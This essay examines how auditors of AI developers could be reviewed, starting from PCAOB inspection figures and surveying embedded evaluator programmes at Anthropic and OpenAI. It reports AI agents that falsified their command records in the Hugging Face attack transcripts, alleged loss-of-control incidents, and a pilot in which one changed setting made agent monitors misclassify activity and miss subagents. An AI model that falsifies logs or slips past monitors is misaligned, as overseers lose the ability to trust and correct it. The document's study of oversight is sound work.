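The PCAOB's latest results show how hard it is to judge auditors without also judging their inspectors. In August 2026, it published reports on its 2025 inspections of the largest US accounting firms. The main measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these figures for the four largest:

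| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| All four | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Inspectors looked at 64 audits per firm in 2025, so the last row corresponds to about 20 deficient audits out of 256, down from about 50 of 255 the year before. Inspections may have made auditors much more careful, but the rate would also have fallen if inspectors had become more lenient.

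George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects leniency. Writing on CLS Blue Sky Blog, he calculates that the chance of random variation producing so large a fall is about 1 in 14,000. His calculation treats the audits as random draws, although the PCAOB picks most of them for their risk. He would have expected a rate of 14% to 17% if earlier trends had continued. Under the Trump administration, the SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff.

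Kramer also finds the dates of the reports odd. The previous year, all four had the same date. This time, the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Firms can challenge a draft report before it becomes final, and Kramer thinks the most plausible explanation is that the board or the SEC intervened, perhaps removing findings that staff had proposed. The drafts are confidential, so he infers this from the timing and political circumstances. He acknowledges that his suspicion is speculation based on speculation, but he considers a sudden improvement at all four firms even more speculative.

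The firms attribute the improvement to their own work. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. EY has an interest in saying so, and its investment couldn't explain the improvement at Deloitte. But a fall in deficiencies was already visible before most of the new board arrived in February 2026. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said in September 2025 that early results showed fewer deficiencies and suggested that the firms' efforts were working. He didn't say how large the fall was, so the new board could still have removed findings later. Inspectors might also have become more lenient before then in response to political pressure.

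Rates at a single firm have changed sharply before. Compliance Week's *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports* gives PwC's rate as 30% in the 2019 inspections and 1.9% in the following year's. EY's rose from 21.4% in 2021 to 46.3% in 2022, according to Brasseur (2024). Swings this large suggest that one year's figure is an unreliable measure of a firm's diligence, though they don't explain why all four firms improved together.

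Results for other firms came out in October. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports that the rate across all inspected firms fell from 38% to 23%. At small US firms outside the global networks, it fell from 53% to 32%. These figures are evidence against the idea that the PCAOB protected only the largest and most influential firms, but a general loosening would also have produced them. The rate rose from 24% to 26% at foreign members of the global networks, which doesn't fit a uniform loosening very well.

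Regulators in other countries didn't see the same improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes an international survey in which inspection findings rose slightly in 2025. This could mean US auditors improved more than others or US inspectors became more lenient.

The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that it was working to identify the factors behind the results. One possibility, besides better auditors or more lenient inspectors, is that it happened to select easier audits.

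Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would be the quickest way to test Kramer's suspicion. If the drafts contained many more deficiencies, someone removed them, and the next question would be whether they had good reasons. Kramer notes that the firms may show this material to their clients' audit committees, and he thinks Congress could demand it. Even if the drafts and final reports matched, inspectors might have become more lenient before writing the drafts.

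To settle that, experienced inspectors could re-examine 100 randomly chosen audits from the 2024 inspections and 100 from the 2025 inspections, without knowing the earlier verdicts or which year each audit came from. If they found deficiencies in about 20% of the first group and 8% of the second, inspectors probably hadn't softened, but if they found about 20% in both, the standard had probably slipped. With samples of this size, a 12-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. Finding out whether the PCAOB had merely chosen easier audits would also require comparing the audits it picks at random each year.

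Someone who reviews AI evaluators could build this test in from the start. Each year, he could have a colleague hide 30 files from earlier years among the new ones, with the dates and old verdicts removed. If the reviewer found as many faults in the old files as he did the first time, but fewer in the new ones, the evaluators would probably have improved. If he found fewer in both, he would have reason to suspect he had become more lenient.

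## How often AI developers and their auditors are examined in late 2026

Hiding old files among new ones only works if someone regularly reviews AI evaluators, and regular review of outside evaluators is still mostly a proposal. Outsiders do examine AI developers, and a few also check the work of safety teams. Who can predict an examination depends largely on what triggers it.

| Arrangement | Subject | How often | What staff know beforehand | Who checks the examiner |
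|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before an OpenAI launch | New models | At major launches | Roughly when the tests will come | None known, apart from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Its models and safeguards | February and August 2026 | Which report is due | METR and SecureBio, for some chapters |
| Inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's agents | Once, over six days | Which incident it concerns | None known |
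| Federal probe and California lawsuit | AI companies | No schedule | Little until it starts | Courts |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Continuing access | That the team is there | None known, apart from Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Selected models, tests and training | Pilots, two of them lasting six weeks and four months | The agreed scope | None known, apart from OpenAI |

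Developers often read an auditor's report before the public does. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. This kind of review is a weak check on the auditor's diligence, because a developer has good reason to point out a false alarm but little reason to mention a fault the auditor missed.

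### Launches and half-yearly reports

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed, among other things, whether the model could plan laboratory work, carry out cyberattacks or deceive the people overseeing it. Tests timed to a launch are easy to foresee, and they may come too late for models that a company already uses internally. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) wrote in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks largely missed the risks of internal use.

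OpenAI's safety staff also answer to the company's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy site that follows OpenAI's governance, quotes committee member Zico Kolter as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions or requests for more data had caused delays many other times. A safety researcher who expects such questions has a reason to prepare good answers, but the site notes that little is known about when and why the committee used its powers.

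Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a fixed schedule. METR reviewed the section on automated R&D, meaning AI systems that do AI research, in the February and August 2026 reports. For the first review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

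The staff who write these reports can guess which chapters outsiders will read. SecureBio piloted a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one report, and is now reviewing the same chapter in the August report.

METR published its August review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covers. According to Gomez and colleagues, major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so the public learns of a disagreement about one model around the time the next is due. The delay makes the review less useful as a warning, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the effect on staff, since they can't rewrite the August report after publishing it.

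Alongside that review, METR published a longer assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and the assessment lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

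In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted details would show other companies how to go faster. Both points seem right. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful evaluator might have reached a different conclusion, but only someone with the same access could find out.

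### Incidents and public authorities

Nobody can schedule their work around an investigation prompted by an unforeseen incident, but the investigators are examining something already known to have gone wrong, and they often have to work fast. OpenAI first gave the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment was much worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

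The investigators were therefore overseeing AI output themselves, and faced the attention problems that come with it. A reviewer could have estimated how much they missed by reading a random sample of the transcripts the agents had passed over.

METR published a proposal for such investigations in July. It calls for researchers to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide. METR has since begun investigating incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models got into outside organisations' systems.

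Most incidents may never get an outside investigation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The figure is an allegation in a lawsuit. If it's right, an inquiry into that attack alone covered little more than 1% of the incidents, and employees who handled the others would have had little reason to expect an outside investigator.

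The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies. Authorities decide when to act and, unlike invited auditors, can usually compel a company to hand over documents. But much government testing is still voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such arrangements with the American and British institutes.

An example from OpenAI's account shows why the length of an examination matters. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and kept testing it after release. Its experts found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other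 websites. If CAISI had stopped after finding the flaws, it would probably have reported them as harmless.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what they publish.

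Anthropic named its first partner on 18 September. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. It also says no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

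METR has the deepest access so far. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing what they cover.

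Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, so Anthropic could in principle block an unfavourable review of its chapter on biological weapons. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access.

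A resident team also sees how staff work on ordinary days, when they aren't preparing for a visitor. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the team is too small: "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff.

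Krell dismisses conclusions about areas the auditors didn't reach as sampling error that looks like assurance. That is too harsh if the six-person team chooses what to read at random, since even a small random sample can expose widespread skipping. But his criticism holds for any area the team never samples.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with separate assignments for four research organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms at length.

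Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. If all six work full-time, that comes to about 500 days of work, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry, on which three people spent six days each. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess.

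METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It can set its own priorities and choose what to search for. OpenAI's staff know which run METR will examine, but not which records from the run it will open. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

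Transluce's assignment is the closest to a review of a safety team. For six weeks, Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are and what they leave out. The two organisations intend to continue for about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results influence release decisions. But Transluce won't be able to tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

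Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will analyse what happens inside models during training and help fix problems. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi.

The strongest complaints concern contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

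If an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo assessor over lunch that her team ignored a monitoring alert, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a careful auditor would want better evidence than one conversation anyway. But many employees may not raise such problems with an assessor if their employer has to know about the conversation.

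Recent dismissals may make them more hesitant. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers who worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face inquiry. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three see the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

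OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about what assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

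Mother Jones objects that OpenAI also approves research team members in many cases and gives each organisation different terms. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) A more important problem for diligence, raised by thezvi, is that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo may discover that a safeguard doesn't work, but a safety team that skipped a promised test would risk discovery only if the gap fell within someone's assignment.

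### Who pays the assessors

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants the money to come from governments or a common pool in the long term. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic through a joint business group the two companies announced in December 2025.

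More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the day Anthropic announced the partnership, asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wrote that, at a minimum, an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to conflict with the first condition. Nothing suggests that its fee depends on its findings, but a firm that hopes to sell Claude to its clients has a reason to avoid findings that would discourage them from buying it.

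METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR says it can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

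Even an unpaid auditor depends on the developer for repeat access. Caroline Siegel-Singh told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings before 2008, when sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. Developers would then no longer control the fee, but they could still shop for lenient auditors as long as they decided who got access.

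### How often internal auditors would come

A developer can also have its own staff check its safety teams. In many large companies, internal auditors examine whether controls work and report directly to the board, so they don't depend on the managers they examine. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, requires something similar. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company decides whether employees or outsiders do this work.

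Gomez and colleagues distinguish how often internal auditors should reconsider what to examine from how often they should carry out audits. Professional standards require auditors to reassess a company's risks at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing the audit plan every quarter. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks in which criminals used its model. By November it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did most of the work, so an audit plan fixed in August would have been out of date within three months.

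Auditors usually examine high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. AI developers change faster than this schedule assumes. With a major release every 110 days, about three new models would come out between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing power used for training doubles roughly every six months, so it would quadruple in a year.

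They therefore recommend different intervals for different subjects:

- Yearly audits suit decision-making structures, such as who may approve a release, because these change slowly.
- Half-yearly or quarterly audits suit the areas of highest risk, or those where a serious incident has just occurred.
- Unscheduled reviews lasting six to eight weeks suit sudden problems, but give only limited assurance.
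- Continuous automated checks can supplement the others, provided someone also oversees the automated system.

Frequent audits take safety staff away from their work. If each audit took two weeks of a team's time, quarterly audits would take eight weeks a year. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" and say that few industries, even high-risk ones, document such frequent audits. They also list the predictability of yearly audits as an advantage because it gives the company a stable rhythm. They focus on keeping information current and containing costs, not on whether people relax between audits. They base their intervals on professional standards and reasoning about the AI industry, so the intervals don't show how often a safety team must be audited to stay careful.

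### From a few weeks to continuous verification

How often auditors come says little about what they could discover once they are there. To make this clearer, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Duration | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Test the model, read documents and interview key staff | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
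| 2 | Months at least | Repeat some of the company's tests and study its decision records | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Monitor models continuously and examine any area of concern | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Add unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

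At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack, but she has to trust most of what the company tells her. At the second level, auditors can detect negligence because they compare the company's policies with what its staff did and repeat some of the staff's tests. A safety team that ran only the tests most flattering to its model might therefore be caught.

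Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought the second level could be ready by mid-2026, the third possibly by early 2027 and the fourth possibly by late 2027. The third and fourth would depend on large investments. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Still, Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend an average of at least $400 million a year, so a lack of money alone probably won't keep audits at the lower levels.

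METR's team at Anthropic already meets some conditions of the third level, since it isn't paid by Anthropic and has broad access to internal systems. But third-level auditors would have full access to every model, and METR can't see the architecture. OpenAI's pilots are closer to the first two levels. Transluce's pilot lasted six weeks, which would be typical of the first level. Apollo's lasted four months and included access to training data, which resembles the second.

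Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic examinations of slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, with reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when those conditions were no longer met. For example, if an auditor approved a model's safeguards in March and the company replaced them in April, her approval could no longer be cited.

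### Who would examine the auditors

The third level includes review of the auditors by an oversight body, which receives their unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Such a body could have checked METR's interpretation of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, without giving rival companies the roadmap that worries McCandlish.

The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say over its standards, which would give them legitimacy. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers, and ask companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the new body would oversee. Their involvement is mildly reassuring, although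 established auditors can also benefit from accreditation if it keeps competitors out.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise him in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether to define what counts as an adequate audit. In Congress, the Frontier Act would write testing requirements into federal law.

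People who follow these laws disagree about how legal requirements affect diligence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who backed both California laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong requirements can prevent companies from testing merely for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks organisations tend to do the minimum when they only want to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. A legal requirement alone didn't keep environmental auditors in Gujarat honest.

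## What the evidence implies for scheduling AI oversight

Anyone who wants AI auditors and safety teams to face regular review has to decide how much to tell them in advance. The case for keeping them guessing depends on four premises:

- They work more carefully when they expect a review, as financial auditors do.
- A reviewer can tell good evaluation work from bad.
- He can keep his choice of work secret until it is too late to improve it.
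- Surprise gains more than it costs.

If one of these is false, a published timetable may work just as well and annoy fewer people.

### Would AI evaluators respond like financial auditors?

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect outside reviews to make developers follow their own safety frameworks, which are their published rules for managing catastrophic risks, more closely. The paper cites research from 2005 in which employees tended to perform better when they anticipated an audit. But that research is much older than the job of AI evaluator, and people who choose this job may not be typical employees.

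Many AI evaluators presumably chose the job because they worry about what AI might do. An evaluator like that would read her transcripts even if nobody ever checked. Her threshold probability, the chance of review needed to make her do the work, is therefore close to zero, and a review can't make her more careful. It might even make her less careful if she takes it as an insult.

However, a safety researcher who cares about the mission still has limited time. If she has four days for a week's work, she may well skip whatever nobody will look at. Her loyalties may also conflict. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and they suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect. She could also persuade herself that delaying her own company's model would help a more reckless competitor.

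A bigger difference is that AI evaluators have less to lose from a bad review than financial auditors do. They have no licence for a regulator to revoke, and a reviewer's findings might never reach the public. One inexpensive remedy is to require the lead evaluator to sign her conclusions. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that this requirement improved results in financial auditing. AI evaluators probably respond to expected reviews in the same direction as financial auditors, but perhaps only weakly until a bad review has consequences for them.

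### Can a reviewer recognise good work?

According to Brundage and colleagues, nobody has yet produced audit criteria for frontier AI that are both widely accepted and detailed enough. Developers' own commitments are often too vague to fill the gap. For example, Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which a team could comply with without consulting anyone.

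Reviewers' skills are another problem. When Homewood and colleagues compared possible reviewers in 2025, they rated AI evaluation firms high on knowledge of AI but low on experience with compliance reviews. They gave the four largest accounting firms the opposite ratings.

If a reviewer can't recognise careless work, choosing files at random for review just penalises people at random. Organisations can test for this before any review counts against anyone. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. Suppose two reviewers grade the same 50 files and each calls 30% of them careless. They would agree on 58% of the files by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so 60% agreement would be almost no evidence that they can recognise careless work.

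Reviewers will probably agree most on narrow questions, such as whether a reported number matches the logs, whether the evaluator ran the tests she listed, and whether a flagrant case of cheating got the right label. It makes sense to penalise failures on these first. Whether she chose good tests is at least as important, but for now the reviewer should discuss that with her without penalising her.

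Even if a second reviewer agreed completely with the evaluator, that wouldn't prove the evaluator was right. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their commands, and their techniques affected roughly 7% of the transcripts that investigators reviewed. A second reviewer who read only the same transcripts could repeat the evaluator's mistakes, so they should compare some of the transcripts with records that the agents couldn't alter.

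Qualified reviewers are also scarce. If each review takes 20 hours, 12 reviews take 240 hours, or six working weeks that the reviewer could have spent testing models. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics and letting people without accreditation do limited technical work. These people could do some re-checks, depending on how much access the work requires.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's inner workings it could see. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when the auditors had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response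 to another.

Both tasks used simple models built for the experiment, so the result may not hold for frontier systems. If it does, a university group could re-check a claim about bias from outside, so it would not have to give the developer notice. Someone with inside access would still be needed to detect whether the developer had tampered with the evidence.

### What can stay secret?

A safety team can usually foresee scrutiny around a launch, so trying to keep the date of a review secret is often futile. But reviewers can announce the date without revealing what they will examine.

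Suppose a team must finish its sabotage tests before a launch on 1 June and knows that a reviewer will arrive on 25 May. On 24 May, the team locks its transcripts, verdicts and list of claims. The next morning, the reviewer draws 30 transcripts to re-read, two tests to rerun and one claim to trace back to its evidence. Nobody could have prepared those items specially, and the reviewer has a week to report any problems before the launch.

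Several proposals for AI already include random draws of this kind. Homewood and colleagues propose that companies turn their safety frameworks into specific controls, and that a reviewer test a random set of controls for each objective. One control might be that two named people monitor whether the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, remains accurate after release. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of a developer's training environments to see whether they reward bad behaviour. Brundage and colleagues recommend random samples of logs as one way to catch a company that withholds information.

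Reviewers can sample finished files without a surprise visit, but this doesn't work for conduct that leaves no file. For example, a reviewer can't use last month's files to check how quickly staff react when an agent tries to escape its test environment unless an agent tried to escape that month. The reviewer instead needs a test whose timing staff can't predict.

### Does surprise gain more than it costs?

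Charnock and colleagues describe an arrangement for unannounced visits to AI developers. A developer would know that a review could happen within an agreed period, but not when. Nuclear, food and drug inspectors already make unannounced visits. Assessors would be more likely to see how the company normally operates, and staff would have a reason to keep up good habits all year.

Unplanned reviews can be hard to arrange, because assessors may need vetting, company laptops, supervision and access to systems, all of which take time to set up. A visit might also force a developer to pause or alter a large training run. Developers can refuse voluntary reviews, and they are more likely to refuse disruptive ones. Gomez and colleagues add that unplanned reviews require teams to respond at short notice, when they may already be handling an incident.

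Perhaps for these reasons, the proposals make little use of surprise. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors be present continuously. Where this isn't yet possible, they recommend periodic reviews, with extra ones after important changes. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for companies that want more than the minimum. Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections for their highest level of assurance, which they considered infeasible in January 2026.

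Surprise also adds little when people can't easily manipulate what the reviewer examines, as Charnock and colleagues point out. In a March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, for example, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the monitors misclassify an agent's activity, so they were much less likely to check it. The monitors also missed the work of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts itself. The pilot succeeded because the assessor had time and access. Although Anthropic had agreed to the visit, it couldn't hide flaws it didn't know about.

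A surprise visit is more valuable where people could put on a good show for a week, as in answering alerts. Some of its costs are avoidable. A developer could vet a pool of reviewers in January and keep laptops ready for them, so that a visit needs a few hours' notice instead of several weeks. It could also have the right to postpone a visit by two days during an emergency, provided the reviewer publishes how often it does so.

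People may also speak less freely when someone is watching. Homewood and colleagues list reasons employees might hold back, including fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, and worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear explanations of what employees may say. But they also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they hadn't shared with senior management.

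A surprise interview seems especially likely to make a researcher guarded. She has had no time to look at her old notes or find out what her contract allows, so the safest thing for her is to say little. Reviewers should therefore schedule interviews and let anyone ask for one. They should also exclude private notes from random inspections. If a stranger might read her half-formed worries, a researcher may stop writing them down, and such worries are often how people first notice a problem.

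Some kinds of surprise cost much more than others. Choosing which files to review after a team has locked them costs almost nothing. Unannounced visits are expensive, and worth it mainly for work that people could temporarily improve if warned.

### A year with 40 pieces of work

Suppose a safety team completes 40 pieces of work in a year, ten each quarter, and a reviewer has time to check 12 of them. As in the earlier example, staff work carefully if the chance of a piece being reviewed is at least 0.2.

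Under one plan, the reviewer comes every December and examines the 12 most recent pieces of work, and everyone knows this in advance. Under the other, he comes at the end of each quarter, after the team has locked its files. He picks the riskiest of that quarter's ten pieces and draws two of the other nine at random. Over the year he reviews four risky pieces and eight of the other 36, so each of the 36 has about a 22% chance of being reviewed (8 / 36). Passing a review doesn't exempt anyone from later ones, so someone whose work passes in March faces the same chance in June.

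Suppose also that careful work has a 5% chance of missing a serious fault and skimmed work a 20% chance:

| | Announced yearly review | Quarterly draws |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces certain to get a review | The 12 latest | The 4 riskiest |
| Chance of review for each other piece | 0 | 0.22 |
| Pieces done carefully | 12 | 40 |
| Pieces with a missed serious fault, on average | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The team under yearly review misses three times as many faults as the team under quarterly draws, but anyone who compared the two plans by their review results would conclude that they worked equally well. Under either plan, the reviewer examines 12 careful pieces and expects to find a missed fault in 0.6 of them (12 × 0.05).

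The quarterly plan has little margin for error. If a review exposes skimming 40% of the time instead of 50%, the threshold for careful work rises to 0.25. Staff then skim all 36 pieces that go into the draw, and the team misses 7.4 faults on average, which is worse than under the announced review. The reviewer could announce at the start of each quarter that he will draw from only seven named pieces instead of nine. Each of these would have a 0.29 chance of being reviewed, so 32 pieces would get careful work and the average number of missed faults would fall to 3.2. Learning to recognise skimming more reliably would be better still.

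If the team would work carefully anyway, both plans lead to two missed faults. The reviewer would still learn more from the random draws, because they are drawn from the whole year's work rather than only the 12 latest pieces. But if five of the 36 pieces were careless and spread over the year, he would miss all five about 27% of the time with eight draws. Eight draws can deter carelessness, but they are too few for him to certify that there was none.

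### Assessors who never leave

An embedded assessor works on site, like the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at every nuclear plant, so staff have no arrival date to predict. But they can learn her habits. If she always reads the weekly incident summary and never opens the alerts that staff dismissed as false, a team that dismisses alerts too readily is unlikely to be caught. She could address this by reviewing a random sample of ten dismissed alerts every Monday, whatever else she plans to do that week.

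Security rules make it harder for an assessor to hide which records she has chosen to check. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers issue company laptops to assessors and log their activity, to prevent leaks. The logs would also show which records each assessor opens. If the team she is examining can see them, it will soon know what she is checking. The developer should therefore restrict access to the logs to security staff outside that team. She could also download 100 records and read only ten, so that the logs wouldn't reveal which ten she chose.

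Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may also move sensitive conversations to places the assessor can't see. A lottery can't prevent this, because she can only draw from records that exist. She might notice that a channel has gone quiet, or that a decision has no recorded discussion, and ask why.

An outside assessor who has worked in a developer's office for a year may begin to see things as her hosts do. Charnock et al. propose that people from her own organisation who don't work at the developer periodically review her findings. These reviewers could fix the dates in advance and then choose at random which of her conclusions to trace back to the evidence. The sample should include some cases she closed without a finding, since an assessor who has grown too friendly with the developer will do the most harm there.

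### Different schedules for different tasks

Much of the work that reviewers would examine is itself oversight of AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides such oversight into at least three layers, with examples from medicine. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient. In systemic oversight, a developer watches for declining accuracy across many patients and retrains the model. In compliance oversight, an officer makes sure the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties. AI developers have similar tasks, and the evidence on frequency and predictability suggests reviewing each differently.

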